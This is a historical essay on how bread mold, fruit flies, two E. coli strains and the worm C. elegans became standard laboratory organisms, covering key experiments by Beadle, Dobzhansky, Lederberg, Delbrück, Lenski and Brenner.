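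They cleared the flies out of the Stanford laboratory and exposed the mold's asexual spores to X-rays. They then crossed the treated mold with an untreated strain and picked out the resulting sexual spores by hand. Each spore has a single set of genes, so a normal copy cannot mask a mutation. They grew each one on a complete medium, with a wide range of vitamins and amino acids, then moved a sample to a minimal medium with only the essentials. A strain that grew only on the complete medium had probably lost the ability to make some nutrient, and they added nutrients back to the minimal medium to find out what it was.

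Nobody knew how rare such mutants would be. According to Horowitz, Beadle and Tatum agreed to test 5,000 spores before giving up. They prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any, so that early failures would not discourage them. Spore 299 produced a strain that needed vitamin B6, and spore 1,085 produced one that needed vitamin B1, or roughly one mutant in 500 spores. They had vowed to continue until they had ten mutants and soon had dozens. When they crossed the mutants with normal mold, half the spores in each sac inherited the defect, as expected if a single gene was responsible.

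(Beadle's lecture dates the start of this work to 1940. Lederberg traces the date to a mix-up between two scientific meetings and puts the first irradiations in February 1941.)

The English physician Archibald Garrod studied alcaptonuria, an inherited condition in which urine turns black in air, and concluded that patients lack a particular enzyme, a protein that speeds up one chemical reaction. Such conditions were hard to study in people. As the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1937, "alcaptonuric men are not available by the dozen for research work". Beadle later said that he and Tatum had added little to Garrod's idea in principle, but could produce such defects almost at will.

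In 1945 Beadle proposed that a single gene usually determines which reaction an enzyme carries out, an idea geneticists call the one gene–one enzyme hypothesis. It holds for many enzymes, but some need more than one gene, and many genes have products that are not enzymes. Beadle insisted that the idea came before the mold experiments, from work on flies in which only one of the 26 eye-color genes had blocked each of the two steps. The mold allowed him to test the hypothesis on many reactions.

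But Beadle had also changed the question. He and Ephrussi had set out to learn how genes act on development, and a mold, though well suited to research on how cells make vitamins, is a poor subject for studying how an animal forms its wings and eyes.

### Variation in wild flies

Dobzhansky had studied ladybird beetles in Kiev before he became a fly geneticist. He wanted to know how much wild populations vary and how natural selection affects that variation, which he could not learn from flies whose variation Bridges had bred out. He and Sturtevant took up *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a woodland fly of North and Central America. *D. melanogaster* comes originally from Africa and has spread around the world with people, which makes it harder to tell whether a local population's genes reflect local conditions or recent transport.

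They found that inversions, the reversed stretches of chromosome that had troubled the mappers, were a convenient measure of variation. The salivary glands of fly larvae contain giant banded chromosomes, and an inversion appears under the microscope as a reversed run of bands. The third chromosome of *D. pseudoobscura* has especially many inversions. *Can patterns of chromosome inversions in Drosophila pseudoobscura predict polyandry* reports more than thirty known arrangements, ten of them common and widespread.

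Many of these inversions overlap, so the two men could use them to work out how the arrangements were related. Suppose that three flies carry the same segments in these orders:

- ABCDEFGH
- AEDCBFGH
- AEDFBCGH

Reversing BCDE in the top order gives the middle one, and reversing CBF in the middle order gives the bottom one. No single reversal turns the top order into the bottom one, so if each step was a single inversion, the middle arrangement must link them. The bands do not show which arrangement came first, because the changes could have started from any of the three.

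Dobzhansky could also count how often each arrangement occurred at different places and times. The shortage of crossovers inside inversions, which had misled the mappers, keeps the genes in an inversion together for many generations, so he could follow the whole block by looking at the bands.

He found that inversion frequencies changed with the seasons and with altitude. *Within-Niche Constant Selection of Drosophila Inversions?* treats this as his fundamental finding, since it implied that strong selection was acting on wild populations. Chance does not easily explain regular seasonal changes, but migration could produce some of the same patterns. *An easy route to the massive karyotyping of complex chromosomal arrangements* finds the strongest evidence for selection in *D. melanogaster* and *D. subobscura*, whose inversions change in frequency with latitude in parallel ways on different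 continents. But because the genes in an inversion stay together, it is difficult to find out which of them selection is acting on.

Dobzhansky would have seen less geographical variation on most other chromosomes. *A population genomic resource for Drosophila pseudoobscura* describes the genomes of 60 lines from across the species' North American range. The researchers found clear differences between populations on the third chromosome, which they attributed to the inversions, but no strong evidence of differences on most of the others. They inbred all 60 lines first, so even this survey of wild variation used some of the methods that produced the standard fly.

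Sturtevant studied the new species, *D. pseudoobscura*, much as he had studied *D. melanogaster*, while Dobzhansky went into the field to study how populations evolve. Their friendship and collaboration deteriorated for several reasons, mainly this disagreement about the purpose of the work. Dobzhansky still relied on the chromosome methods he had learned in Morgan's group, and Lamm (2015), in *Systems Thinking Versus Population Thinking*, places him in a mechanistic tradition within genetics.

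Dobzhansky later took the work to Brazil, which he visited four times between 1943 and 1960. *Of Epistemes and Insects* recounts that he released irradiated laboratory flies there to compare them with wild ones. He expected naturally occurring lethal genes to do less harm to a population than those caused by radiation, because selection had already limited their effects. He wanted to know how populations lived with such lethals, which Bridges had bred out of his stocks.

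### The fly's return to development

Meanwhile, a few geneticists continued to study development in the standard fly. In the 1940s Edward Lewis, a former student of Sturtevant's at Caltech, began working on the bithorax mutants, the first of which Bridges had found in 1915. In these flies, part of the third segment of the thorax develops like the second, and the small balancing organs behind the wings become partly winglike. By combining mutations, Lewis eventually bred flies with four full wings.

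Lewis had started with a question from genetic mapping, whether mutations that lie extremely close together belong to one gene or several. In 1978 he reported that the genes in the bithorax group lie along the chromosome in the same order as the body segments they affect. He could hardly have discovered this in an animal without a detailed genetic map.

Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus, at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg, looked for such genes systematically with a screen, in which geneticists cause mutations at random and examine the offspring for defects in a chosen process. *The need for unbiased genetic screens to dissect aggression in Drosophila melanogaster* places Beadle and Tatum's mold experiment first in a long line of screens. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus were therefore studying flies with an approach that Beadle had developed after he stopped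 working on them.

Researchers fed male flies a chemical that causes mutations and bred a separate line from each treated chromosome. They then mated carriers within each line, so about a quarter of the embryos had two copies of that chromosome. Many of these embryos died before hatching, and the researchers examined their skin under a microscope. A normal larva has a belt of tiny hooks on each segment, which made missing or reversed segments easy to spot.

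Beadle and Tatum had complained that geneticists could study only nonlethal traits. Fly workers got around this with balancer chromosomes, which carry several inversions and a visible marker. A fly with one lethal mutation and one balancer survives, and the inversions prevent crossing over from separating the mutation from the rest of its chromosome. Muller had built an early balancer for his X-ray experiments in the 1920s.

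Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus examined many thousands of fly lines. Their 1980 report described 15 genes that affect the pattern of segments, and they judged that these were probably most of the fly's genes of that kind. Mutations in some genes removed a block of neighboring segments, while others removed parts of every second segment. Mutations in a third group removed part of every segment, often leaving a mirror image of the remainder in its place. These defects suggested that the embryo divides itself in stages, from large regions to single segments.

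In 1983 and 1984, laboratories in Basel and Indiana independently found that several genes controlling the fly's body plan share a stretch of about 180 DNA letters, now called the homeobox. It encodes a part of a protein that attaches to DNA and helps switch other genes on or off. Biologists soon found homeoboxes in frogs, mice and humans, which was evidence that fly mutants could help explain development in animals that look nothing like flies.

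The old mutants proved useful in this work. Loomis, in *Life Sciences*, describes an eye mutation that geneticists found in 1913. More than seventy years later, researchers traced it to a piece of mobile DNA inserted into a homeobox gene called *rough*. The normal gene appears to control other genes in two cells of each facet of the eye, and neighboring cells need those genes to develop properly. Morgan's contemporaries could not have learned this from the mutant, but a later laboratory could because fly workers had kept and described it.

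Reliance on the standard fly seems to have delayed the study of development. But researchers could not have revived it with stocks and maps alone, because they also needed screens and ways to isolate and read DNA. Beadle had good reasons to leave the fly in 1941, and even after the homeobox discovery Lederberg wrote that most of its visible traits "still very nearly defy" simple analysis. Nobody can say how much sooner the answers would have come if more geneticists had kept working on the problem.

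No improvement in technique could recover natural variation that Bridges had removed from a stock, but geneticists could still turn to wild flies. They have collected wild *D. melanogaster* on several continents and studied inversions in them much as Dobzhansky did in *D. pseudoobscura*.

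## How two strains of E. coli became the standard bacteria

Bridges needed about ten years of breeding to produce a uniform fly, but bacteriologists could get a uniform strain of *E. coli* overnight because it reproduces by dividing in two. A single cell spread on nutrient jelly grows into a visible colony of millions of cells, genetically identical apart from a few new mutations. Many laboratories, however, started from different cells, so researchers who wanted to compare results had to agree on a strain. K-12 became a standard strain mostly by luck, and B became one through an agreement among people who studied viruses.

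### A strain from a teaching collection

Clifton (1950), a bacteriologist at Stanford, gave the history of K-12 in a letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. A Dr. Blair had isolated it in the fall of 1922 from the stools of a patient recovering from diphtheria. Stanford had kept it in its stock collection since 1925, and students there practiced on it. Nobody seems to have picked it for any special property.

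In *Genetic Recombination in Bacteria*, Lederberg (1987) recalls that Tatum took K-12 from the collection for an enzyme he needed in his work on bread mold. When Tatum later wanted nutritional mutants of a bacterium, he used the strain he already had. Discover's *Microcosm Winner #1* says that Tatum and the physicist Max Delbrück, who worked with strain B, both ended up with *E. coli* "almost by accident".

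Geneticists had little use for bacteria at the time because they studied genes by crossing organisms, and as far as anyone knew, bacteria reproduced only by dividing. Some biologists, including Julian Huxley, doubted that bacteria had separate genes at all. Lederberg, then a medical student at Columbia, thought nobody had tested the question properly. Earlier researchers had looked through mixed cultures for new combinations of traits, and would have missed any mating that involved fewer than about one cell in a thousand.

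According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Development of Bacterial Genetics*, Lederberg made his first mutants at Columbia from a strain that turned out to be sterile. His teacher Francis Ryan then suggested that he work with Tatum, who had moved to Yale and already had suitable mutants of K-12. Lederberg arrived there in March 1946.

### Why Lederberg used double mutants

The experiment relied on the minimal medium that Beadle and Tatum had used for the mold. If one strain cannot make nutrient A and another cannot make nutrient B, neither can grow on a medium that lacks both. A cell that inherits the working gene from each strain can, so the researcher can spread a billion cells on the medium and wait for the few that grow.

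But mutants sometimes recover by themselves. Tatum and Lederberg (1947), in *Gene Recombination in the Bacterium Escherichia coli*, report that about one cell in ten million in a culture of single mutants had reverted, meaning that it had regained the lost ability through a new mutation. They therefore crossed strains with two defects each. One needed biotin and methionine, and the other needed threonine and proline. The two defects in a strain reverted independently, so the chance of both reverting in one cell was the product of two very small numbers. Among a billion cells, the expected numbers of colonies from reversion alone are:

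- single mutant: 10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100 colonies
- double mutant: 10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 0.00001 colonies

Tatum and Lederberg got about 100 colonies per billion cells when they grew the two double mutants together, and none when they grew each one separately. Single mutants would have produced about as many colonies by reversion alone, so using them would have made it hard to tell mating from reversion.

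Lederberg (1996), in *Genetic Recombination in Escherichia coli*, dates the first clear result to June 2, 1946. He presented the work that July at a Cold Spring Harbor symposium, where the French microbiologist André Lwoff suggested that the colonies might instead be mixtures of the two parents, each supplying the nutrients the other lacked.

Lederberg had an answer because he had included a trait that the medium did not select for. One parent was resistant to T1, a virus that attacks *E. coli*, and the other was sensitive. Some of the new colonies were resistant and others were sensitive. If a sensitive colony had been a mixture of the two parents, the virus would have killed only one of them, but it killed the whole colony. The geneticist Max Zelle later helped settle the matter by isolating single cells under a microscope, growing them, and showing that they bred true.

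Loose DNA was harder to rule out as the explanation. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues had shown that DNA from one strain of pneumonia bacteria could change a trait in another. Tatum and Lederberg grew one mutant in liquid filtered from a culture of the other, and no colonies appeared. They admitted that this was not proof, since the conditions might have been wrong. Bernard Davis supplied better evidence in 1950 by separating the two strains with a glass filter that let liquid through but not cells. The exchange of genes stopped, so the cells evidently had to touch.

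### One strain in twenty

The bacteriologist Salvador Luria promptly tried to repeat the experiment with strain B and failed. Lederberg writes that people at Caltech made much of this failure until Aaron Novick and Leo Szilard in Chicago said they had repeated the result with K-12 without trouble.

Lederberg later found that only about one *E. coli* strain in twenty would have worked with his method. A researcher picking strains at random would have had to try about fourteen for an even chance of success, and make a new set of double mutants for each. K-12 worked because, unlike strain B, it carried F, a small ring of DNA that enables its host to pass genes to another cell.

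A researcher who followed the best-established standard in bacterial genetics would therefore have concluded that bacteria do not mate. Lederberg guesses that someone would have discovered mating by the 1950s or 1960s anyway, perhaps through the spread of drug resistance. This is plausible, though he calls it speculation.

Lederberg's progress then slowed because he expected bacteria to mate as animals do, with both parents contributing all their genes. The map he drew on this basis became extremely complicated. In 1952 William Hayes showed that one cell acts as donor and passes only some of its genes to the other. Élie Wollman and François Jacob later separated mating cells at different times and checked which genes had been transferred. The whole chromosome takes about 100 minutes to transfer, so bacterial geneticists came to measure distances between genes in minutes, while fly geneticists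 used percentages of crossing over.

### The phage treaty

Strain B has a less certain history. It probably descends from bacteria that Félix d'Herelle kept at the Pasteur Institute in Paris around 1918, which passed through laboratories in Brussels and New York before reaching Delbrück and Luria. They named it B in 1942.

Delbrück wanted to know what a gene is and thought he could learn most from the simplest thing that copies itself. He chose bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One phage enters a cell, and half an hour later the cell bursts and releases about 200 more.

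Until 1944 most phage researchers worked on viruses and bacteria they had personally isolated. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) says this made it almost impossible to build up comparable knowledge. If one laboratory counted 200 new phages per cell and another counted 50, the cause could have been the virus, the host or the method. Delbrück negotiated what his colleagues called the "phage treaty", under which they would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and one host, strain B. Two laboratories that disagreed could then rule out differences in the virus and host and look at their methods.

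Delbrück also trained people to work this way. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, with an admission test in multiplying and dividing large numbers. The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 students. Of the roughly 130 who took the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Demerec, who had helped start the fly workers' newsletter, directed the laboratory there and had switched from flies to bacteria and phages.

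Luria and Delbrück had already used one strain and one phage, T1, in 1943 to test whether bacteria become resistant because they are exposed to the phage or whether resistant mutants exist beforehand. They grew many small cultures separately and then exposed each one to T1. If exposure caused resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If mutations happened earlier and at random, a few cultures should have had a great many survivors, all descended from one early mutant. The counts varied far more than the first hypothesis predicted, which was strong evidence that bacteria mutate much as flies do.

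The treaty also had a drawback. All seven phages kill the cells they infect, so work on them could not show that many other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium's chromosome for generations. Delbrück long doubted that any phages did this. Lwoff showed around 1950 that they do, using a different bacterium, and Esther Lederberg, Joshua's wife, found that K-12 had been carrying such a phage, called lambda, all along.

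### What researchers did with the two strains

Seymour Benzer used the difference between the strains to map mutations within a single gene. Certain mutants of phage T4 can multiply in strain B but not in K-12 that carries phage lambda. Benzer infected B with two such mutants at once and transferred their offspring to the lambda-carrying K-12, where only phages that had recombined into a working form could multiply. This let him detect recombinants so rare that Sturtevant would have needed an impossible number of flies to find them.

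In 1961 Francis Crick, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues studied how cells read DNA, using mutations that add or remove one DNA letter in the same phage genes. One or two additions ruined the gene, but three close together often restored it. This suggested that cells read DNA in groups of three letters, because a third addition would put the reading back in step. The same year, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA containing only the letter U to an extract of *E. coli*. The extract produced a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine, which gave them the first word of the genetic code.

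Jacob and Jacques Monod, in Paris, studied how *E. coli* turns genes on and off. The bacterium makes the enzymes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, mainly when lactose is available. Three neighboring genes encode proteins for this job and are controlled together as a unit called the lac operon. A separate gene encodes a repressor, a protein that binds to the DNA in front of these three genes and blocks their use. When lactose enters the cell, a sugar made from it binds to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA.

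Much of the evidence came from mating bacteria. With Arthur Pardee, Jacob and Monod crossed donors that had working copies of the repressor gene and an enzyme gene with recipients that had neither. They added no lactose. The recipients began making the enzyme within minutes of receiving its gene, then stopped an hour or two later. The simplest explanation was that the enzyme gene worked as soon as it arrived, while the repressor took time to build up.

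Biologists first worked out how cells copy and read DNA by studying *E. coli*, as *The Natural History of Model Organisms* notes, and genetic engineers then used this knowledge. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues reported that they had joined pieces of DNA in a test tube and put them into *E. coli*, which copied them each time it divided. Molecular biologists call this cloning. The team cut the DNA with restriction enzymes, which biologists had discovered while investigating why phages grown in one strain of *E. coli* often grow poorly in another.

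### E. coli and the elephant

Monod liked to say that what is true of *E. coli* is true of the elephant. By the early 1960s this was a reasonable bet, and on the basic machinery of the cell it mostly paid off:

| Feature | *E. coli* | Elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic material | DNA | DNA |
| Genetic code | Three letters per amino acid | The same, with small differences in mitochondria |
| Making a protein | Ribosomes read an RNA copy of the gene | The same in outline |
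| Control of genes | Proteins bind to DNA near the gene | The same principle, with many more proteins, some acting from far away |
| Layout of a gene | Nearly always one continuous stretch | Usually split into pieces |
| Neighboring genes | Often share one switch | Mostly have their own switches |
| Packing of DNA | No nucleus and no true histones | Wound around histones inside a nucleus |
| Mating | One cell passes part of its genes to another | Each parent contributes a full set |

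In the 1960s Charles Yanofsky showed that the order of mutations along an *E. coli* gene matches the order of the changed amino acids in its protein. Most biologists assumed that animal genes were also continuous, so they were surprised in 1977 when two groups studying a virus that infects human cells found genes interrupted by long stretches that the cell cuts out of the RNA before reading it. *E. coli* lacks the machinery to make these cuts, so anyone who wants it to produce a human protein generally has to supply an uninterrupted version of the gene.

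Chromatin, the combination of DNA and the proteins that package it, was a larger gap. Animal cells wind their DNA around proteins called histones, and tight winding can keep a gene switched off through many cell divisions. A liver cell and a nerve cell have nearly the same genes but use different ones, partly because of this packaging. In the lac operon, by contrast, the genes are ready for use unless a repressor blocks them. Biologists could infer from the operon that proteins control genes by binding to DNA, but not how an animal keeps its tissues different.

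Monod's claim therefore holds for the machinery that nearly all cells share, but it is unreliable for anything that depends on having a nucleus or a body. It does not always hold even for other strains of *E. coli*.

### What K-12 lost

Wild *E. coli* lives in the gut, where it has to survive bile, immune defenses and hundreds of competing species. K-12 has spent a century in flasks and tubes, where a mutation that disables one of these defenses costs it little. It has lost the O antigen, a coat of sugar chains on the cell surface that helps protect many wild strains. It can no longer thrive in the intestine. A deletion of 3,205 DNA letters removed its ability to feed on certain sugars found there. Many laboratory strains also form biofilms poorly or not at all. (Biofilms are the sticky layers in which bacteria cling to surfaces.)

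Researchers made other changes themselves, treating K-12 with X-rays, ultraviolet light and nitrogen mustard to produce mutants, and later removing lambda and F from some lines. They did not always keep good records, so Barbara Bachmann at Yale had to reconstruct the pedigrees from notebooks and correspondence. According to a Healthcare in Europe report on a 2023 study, K-12 and its derivatives accumulated genetic differences after being sent to laboratories around the world. As a result, two groups that both say they work on K-12 may be using noticeably different bacteria.

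The losses had one clear benefit. K-12 survived poorly in the gut, and this was an argument for using it as a host when biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the risks of moving genes between species.

Genetic differences between strains were a serious problem for anyone who took K-12 as typical of its species. When Lukjancenko, Wassenaar and Ussery compared 61 sequenced *E. coli* genomes in 2010, they found that only about a fifth of the genes in a typical strain were present in all of them. The share depends on the strains and the cutoff, and counting genes that nearly every strain has gives a much larger shared set. But even by that count, any one strain lacks a large part of what *E. coli* can do.

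Many of the genes K-12 lacks matter in medicine. The strain O157:H7, which can cause bloody diarrhea and kidney failure, has more than a thousand genes that K-12 lacks, including those for its toxins. *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, also belongs among the *E. coli* strains by descent, although doctors long treated it as a separate group. Researchers could learn from K-12 how such bacteria copy their DNA, but they had to study the dangerous strains to learn how those strains make people ill. Findings about K-12's surface may not apply even to other *E. coli* isolated in hospitals, although findings about its ribosomes may apply to organisms as distantly related as elephants.

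### Letting a standard strain evolve

Richard Lenski designed an experiment to study laboratory adaptation, which is a nuisance to researchers who want a constant organism. In 1988 he started twelve populations from two nearly identical descendants of strain B and let them evolve in flasks of glucose solution. Every day a member of his laboratory moves 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over between six and seven generations.

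B does not mate, which had been a problem for Luria but suited Lenski. A mutation that appears in one cell can spread only through that cell's descendants, so its history is much easier to follow. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them to compete against their descendants.

Jeffrey Barrick took over the experiment in Texas in 2022 and brought it back to Michigan State University in 2025. The group restarted it at 82,000 generations on September 10 and froze samples that November at 82,500 generations, the latest count given in *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025).

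At first the twelve populations changed in similar ways. Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the cells became larger and started growing sooner after each transfer. Branches with different mutations often coexisted for long periods, although Lenski had expected each useful mutation to take over its population.

The most striking change came in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, when one flask turned unusually cloudy. The solution contains citrate as well as glucose, but *E. coli* ordinarily cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. Bacteriologists use this inability to tell it from relatives such as *Salmonella*, and Clifton had listed the trait among K-12's characteristics in his letter. Some cells in the flask had acquired an extra copy of a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, and the new copy was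 in a position where it was active when oxygen was present.

Zachary Blount, then Lenski's student, thawed samples from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. A few samples from about generation 20,000 onward produced bacteria that could eat citrate, but earlier samples did not. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the change more likely. None of the other eleven populations is known to have evolved this ability.

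## How C. elegans was chosen in advance for a complete description

Morgan already had flies when he turned to gene mapping, and K-12 came from a teaching collection. By contrast, Sydney Brenner, who had worked with Crick on how cells read DNA, decided in 1963 to study how genes direct an animal's development, and only then looked for an animal. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* finds that the history of *C. elegans* involved much more planning and design than that of the fly, though luck also played a part.

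### The search for an animal

Brenner worked at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. Three of its members had won Nobel Prizes in 1962, and the Medical Research Council, which funded the laboratory, wanted to know how it planned to expand. Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reprints a letter that Brenner wrote to the laboratory's director, Max Perutz, in June 1963. Brenner expected molecular biologists to solve nearly all their "classical" problems within ten years and thought they should move on to development and the nervous system. They had succeeded with bacteria and phages by breaking complicated processes into simple steps. Brenner wanted to do the same with a small animal but had not chosen one, and he called his ideas "still fluid".

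By October Brenner had a list of requirements. The animal had to breed quickly, grow easily and be small enough to handle in large numbers, like a microbe. It also had to be suitable for genetic crosses and have few enough cells for researchers to follow each one. He proposed the roundworm *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, which has about a thousand cells, and said he would begin by identifying them all and tracing their descent. Officials at the Medical Research Council worried that this was ordinary biology, and James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Crick, said he would not have given Brenner "a penny" for it.

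Brenner also wanted to see how nerve cells connect, which takes an electron microscope. Its field of view is tiny, so the whole animal had to be about a millimeter long. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), Brenner rejected the fruit fly, despite its good genetics, because it had about 100,000 nerve cells, and the slime mold *Dictyostelium* because it had none. He collected other small invertebrates, some from local ponds, and his technician Nichol Thomson sliced and photographed them. *Of Worms and Programmes* (de Chadarevian, 1998) reports that they tested around sixty species of roundworm, a few from Brenner's backyard.

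*C. elegans* nearly failed this test. Thomson's first specimen was a dauer larva, a dormant form with a tough skin, and the pictures were poor. The species met the other requirements so well that Brenner asked him to try again, and this time an adult specimen gave a clear image of the nervous system. Brenner preferred *C. elegans* to *C. briggsae* because it grew better in his laboratory.

Other biologists with similar aims chose different animals. Benzer took up the fly, and Gunther Stent, at Berkeley, took up the leech. Jacob tried to establish *C. elegans* in Paris, gave up and turned to the mouse. Brenner's requirements did not include two of the worm's most useful features, its transparent body and small genome, which researchers exploited only later.

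Brenner's initial plan was less complete than his later account suggests. From the start he proposed to identify every cell, but not to map every neural connection. In 1974 he recalled that he had wanted an animal whose entire nervous system he could describe, but in a letter of June 1963 he had presented the nervous system as a distant project, perhaps for insects. Ankeny (2001) finds that it became the laboratory's main interest in worms only around 1966. According to de Chadarevian, Brenner at first hoped that a single ganglion, or cluster of neurons, would be enough, and the aim of describing the whole worm emerged gradually.

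### What Nigon and Dougherty had already done

Researchers were already using *C. elegans* before Brenner chose it. Nigon and Félix (2017), in *History of research on C. elegans and other free-living nematodes*, trace its use in research to Émile Maupas, who chose it as his reference species in 1900. Victor Nigon learned to cross it in France in the 1940s and 1950s. Most *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites, which make both sperm and eggs and fertilize themselves. A few are males, which can mate with the hermaphrodites. Nigon found that hermaphrodites have two X chromosomes and males have one, and he correctly inferred that sex depends on the ratio of X chromosomes to other chromosomes.

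In 1948, Ellsworth Dougherty, at Berkeley, proposed that geneticists should use such worms. He and Nigon studied an early mutant, a dwarf *C. briggsae*. Dougherty then worked mostly on finding a medium of known composition, which he needed to look for nutritional mutants like those of Beadle and Tatum. Brenner avoided this problem by feeding his worms live *E. coli*. He wrote to Dougherty in October 1963 and received a strain from Bristol, England.

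Self-fertilization spared Brenner most of the breeding that had occupied Bridges for ten years. Each generation of self-fertilization halves, on average, the share of genes for which a worm carries two different versions. After ten generations, or about five weeks, less than a thousandth of the original share remains. Ankeny points out that Brenner standardized his animal mainly by choosing a species and strain that varied little, a strategy he took from work on bacteria and phages.

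### The mutants of 1974

Brenner published his first large set of results in *The Genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans* (1974). He soaked young adults for four hours in ethyl methanesulfonate, a chemical that causes mutations, and let them reproduce. Most mutations are recessive, so the first generation usually looked normal. But when a worm with one copy of a recessive mutation fertilized itself, about a quarter of its offspring inherited two copies and showed the defect. A fly geneticist would have had to mate relatives to get the same result.

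Brenner collected 619 mutants in two ways. He picked 550 from crowded plates, a fast method that missed worms that grew slowly or looked abnormal only as adults. For a fairer sample, he put 318 first-generation worms on separate plates and found 69 mutants among their offspring, about one for every five worms plated. Morgan, who relied on spontaneous mutations, had found mutants far less often.

About two thirds of the mutants were "uncoordinated", with defects ranging from a slightly odd wriggle to paralysis. Brenner was looking for such worms, so the proportion does not show how many of the worm's genes affect movement. A paralyzed worm can still reproduce, because it can lie in its food and fertilize itself, whereas a paralyzed fly cannot mate. Some of these worms could not lay their eggs, so the young hatched inside the parent and ate it.

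He characterized about 300 of the mutants and assigned them to roughly 100 genes, 77 of which affected movement. He mapped the genes to six groups, matching the worm's six pairs of chromosomes. But he could not tell from the map why a worm moved badly; for that he needed to know how a normal worm is built.

### Tracing every cell

John Sulston, a member of Brenner's group, discovered that he could use a light microscope to watch cells divide inside a living worm. He saw the nerve cord along a larva's belly grow from 15 cells to 57 within hours of hatching. This was a surprise, since Brenner had stated in his 1963 proposal that the number of cells does not increase after hatching.

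By 1983 Sulston and his colleagues had traced the entire cell lineage, the family tree of divisions from fertilized egg to adult. The hermaphrodite produces 1,090 somatic cells (those outside the germ line, which makes eggs and sperm). Of these, 131 die during development, leaving 959 in the adult. Nearly every worm makes the same cells by the same divisions.

This regularity made a complete description possible. A biologist who lost track of a cell in one worm could find the same cell in the next, and several people could combine their observations into one tree. Mice have no such tree, because corresponding cells do not have the same ancestry in every embryo. The worm's tree also let researchers detect small defects, because one extra cell in a known place was enough to identify a mutant.

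Robert Horvitz and his colleagues used this to study programmed cell death. In some mutants already known, dead cells lingered as visible beads. Hilary Ellis and Horvitz caused further mutations in these worms and looked for animals with no beads. In 1986 they reported that in worms without a working *ced-3* gene, cells that would normally die survived. Loss of a second gene, *ced-4*, had the same effect, while a third gene, *ced-9*, was found to protect cells from death. The *ced-9* protein inhibits the *ced-4* protein, which otherwise activates the *ced-3* protein, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins.

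The human counterpart of *ced-9* is BCL-2, which helps some cancer cells survive. In 1992 David Vaux and his colleagues put the human gene into worms and found that it prevented some of the cell deaths. This result is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar DNA sequences are.

### What a fixed lineage leaves out

Cells might develop the same way in every worm because ancestry determines their fate, or because they always have the same neighbors. Sulston tested this by killing single cells with a laser. In most cases the neighbors developed as usual and nothing replaced the dead cell, but in a few cases a neighbor took on a different fate. Emmons concludes that both ancestry and local signals matter, as they do in all animals.

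The same result makes the worm a poor subject for studying some kinds of development, such as how an embryo makes up for lost cells or how an animal regrows a limb. Most of its body plan also stays the same whatever the conditions, which is why Brenner could expect to describe it completely. The biologist Jessica Bolker has argued more generally that standard organisms make development look less responsive to the environment than it is.

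The dauer larva is the main exception. A young worm that is hungry, crowded or too warm can enter this dormant stage and resume growth when conditions improve. *Dauer formation induced by high temperatures in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports a moderate increase in dauer formation between 15 and 25 degrees Celsius and a very strong one at 27. Geneticists have studied this switch in detail, but because it is between two set courses of development, it is a less useful guide to traits that vary gradually with food or temperature.

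The lineage also disappointed Brenner. De Chadarevian shows that he had expected genes to contain a logical program for development, an idea he took partly from computing. Stent objected that a process can be regular without a program. He gave the example of plants, which colonize a bare island in a predictable order although no plant carries instructions for the resulting forest. By 1984 Brenner had largely accepted this view. The lineage was the same in every worm, but he could find no rule for it, and he said there was hardly a shorter way to state a rule than "just describing what there is".

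De Chadarevian thinks the project survived this change of mind because it had never been only about the program. Ankeny goes further and places the early work in a descriptive tradition, arguing that biologists need a thorough description of an organism before they can form good hypotheses about it. Her account helps explain why researchers who never shared Brenner's theory still use the lineage.

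### The wiring diagram

Brenner's group began reconstructing the worm's nervous system in earnest in 1969, when John White joined the group. Thomson cut worms into thousands of extremely thin slices, and the others followed each neuron through photographs of the slices. White first built a computer system to do this, but the machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory. In the end the technician Eileen Southgate traced most of the neurons by hand on large prints with colored pens.

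White, Southgate, Thomson and Brenner published the diagram in a 340-page article in 1986. It shows 302 neurons of 118 types. Emmons counts about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, where electrical current passes directly between cells. About 2,000 more connections run from neurons to muscles.

The diagram of the worm's nervous system combines several animals, so no single worm matches it exactly. The group had several incomplete series of slices and joined them where they overlapped, which worked because the same neurons appeared in each animal. The article called the result "canonical". Ankeny notes that the worms' connections differed in minor ways even though the worms were genetically identical, so the diagram is better as a guide to the typical worm than as a record of individual variation. The tracing was very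 accurate, and when later researchers made neurons glow in living worms, they found only one error.

For some behaviors the diagram worked as Brenner had hoped. It showed one set of motor neurons that seemed to drive forward movement and another that seemed to drive backward movement. White, Sulston and Martin Chalfie confirmed this by killing each set with a laser. Chalfie and Sulston also traced the response to a light touch. Touch cells in the head connect to the circuit for moving backward and those in the tail to the circuit for moving forward, so the worm moves away from whatever touches it.

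The diagram also helped explain some of the mutants. Worms with a defective *unc-4* gene swim forward normally but curl up when touched on the head. White found that some of their backward motor neurons had the connections that normally go to forward motor neurons. David Miller later showed that the gene encodes a protein that controls other genes. Such clear cases were a minority. Of the 30 genes behind the uncoordinated mutants that the group first examined under the electron microscope, 11 encode proteins that all cells use and 8 encode parts of synapses. Brenner had expected to find many genes for molecular labels that determine which partners neurons connect to, but researchers have found few.

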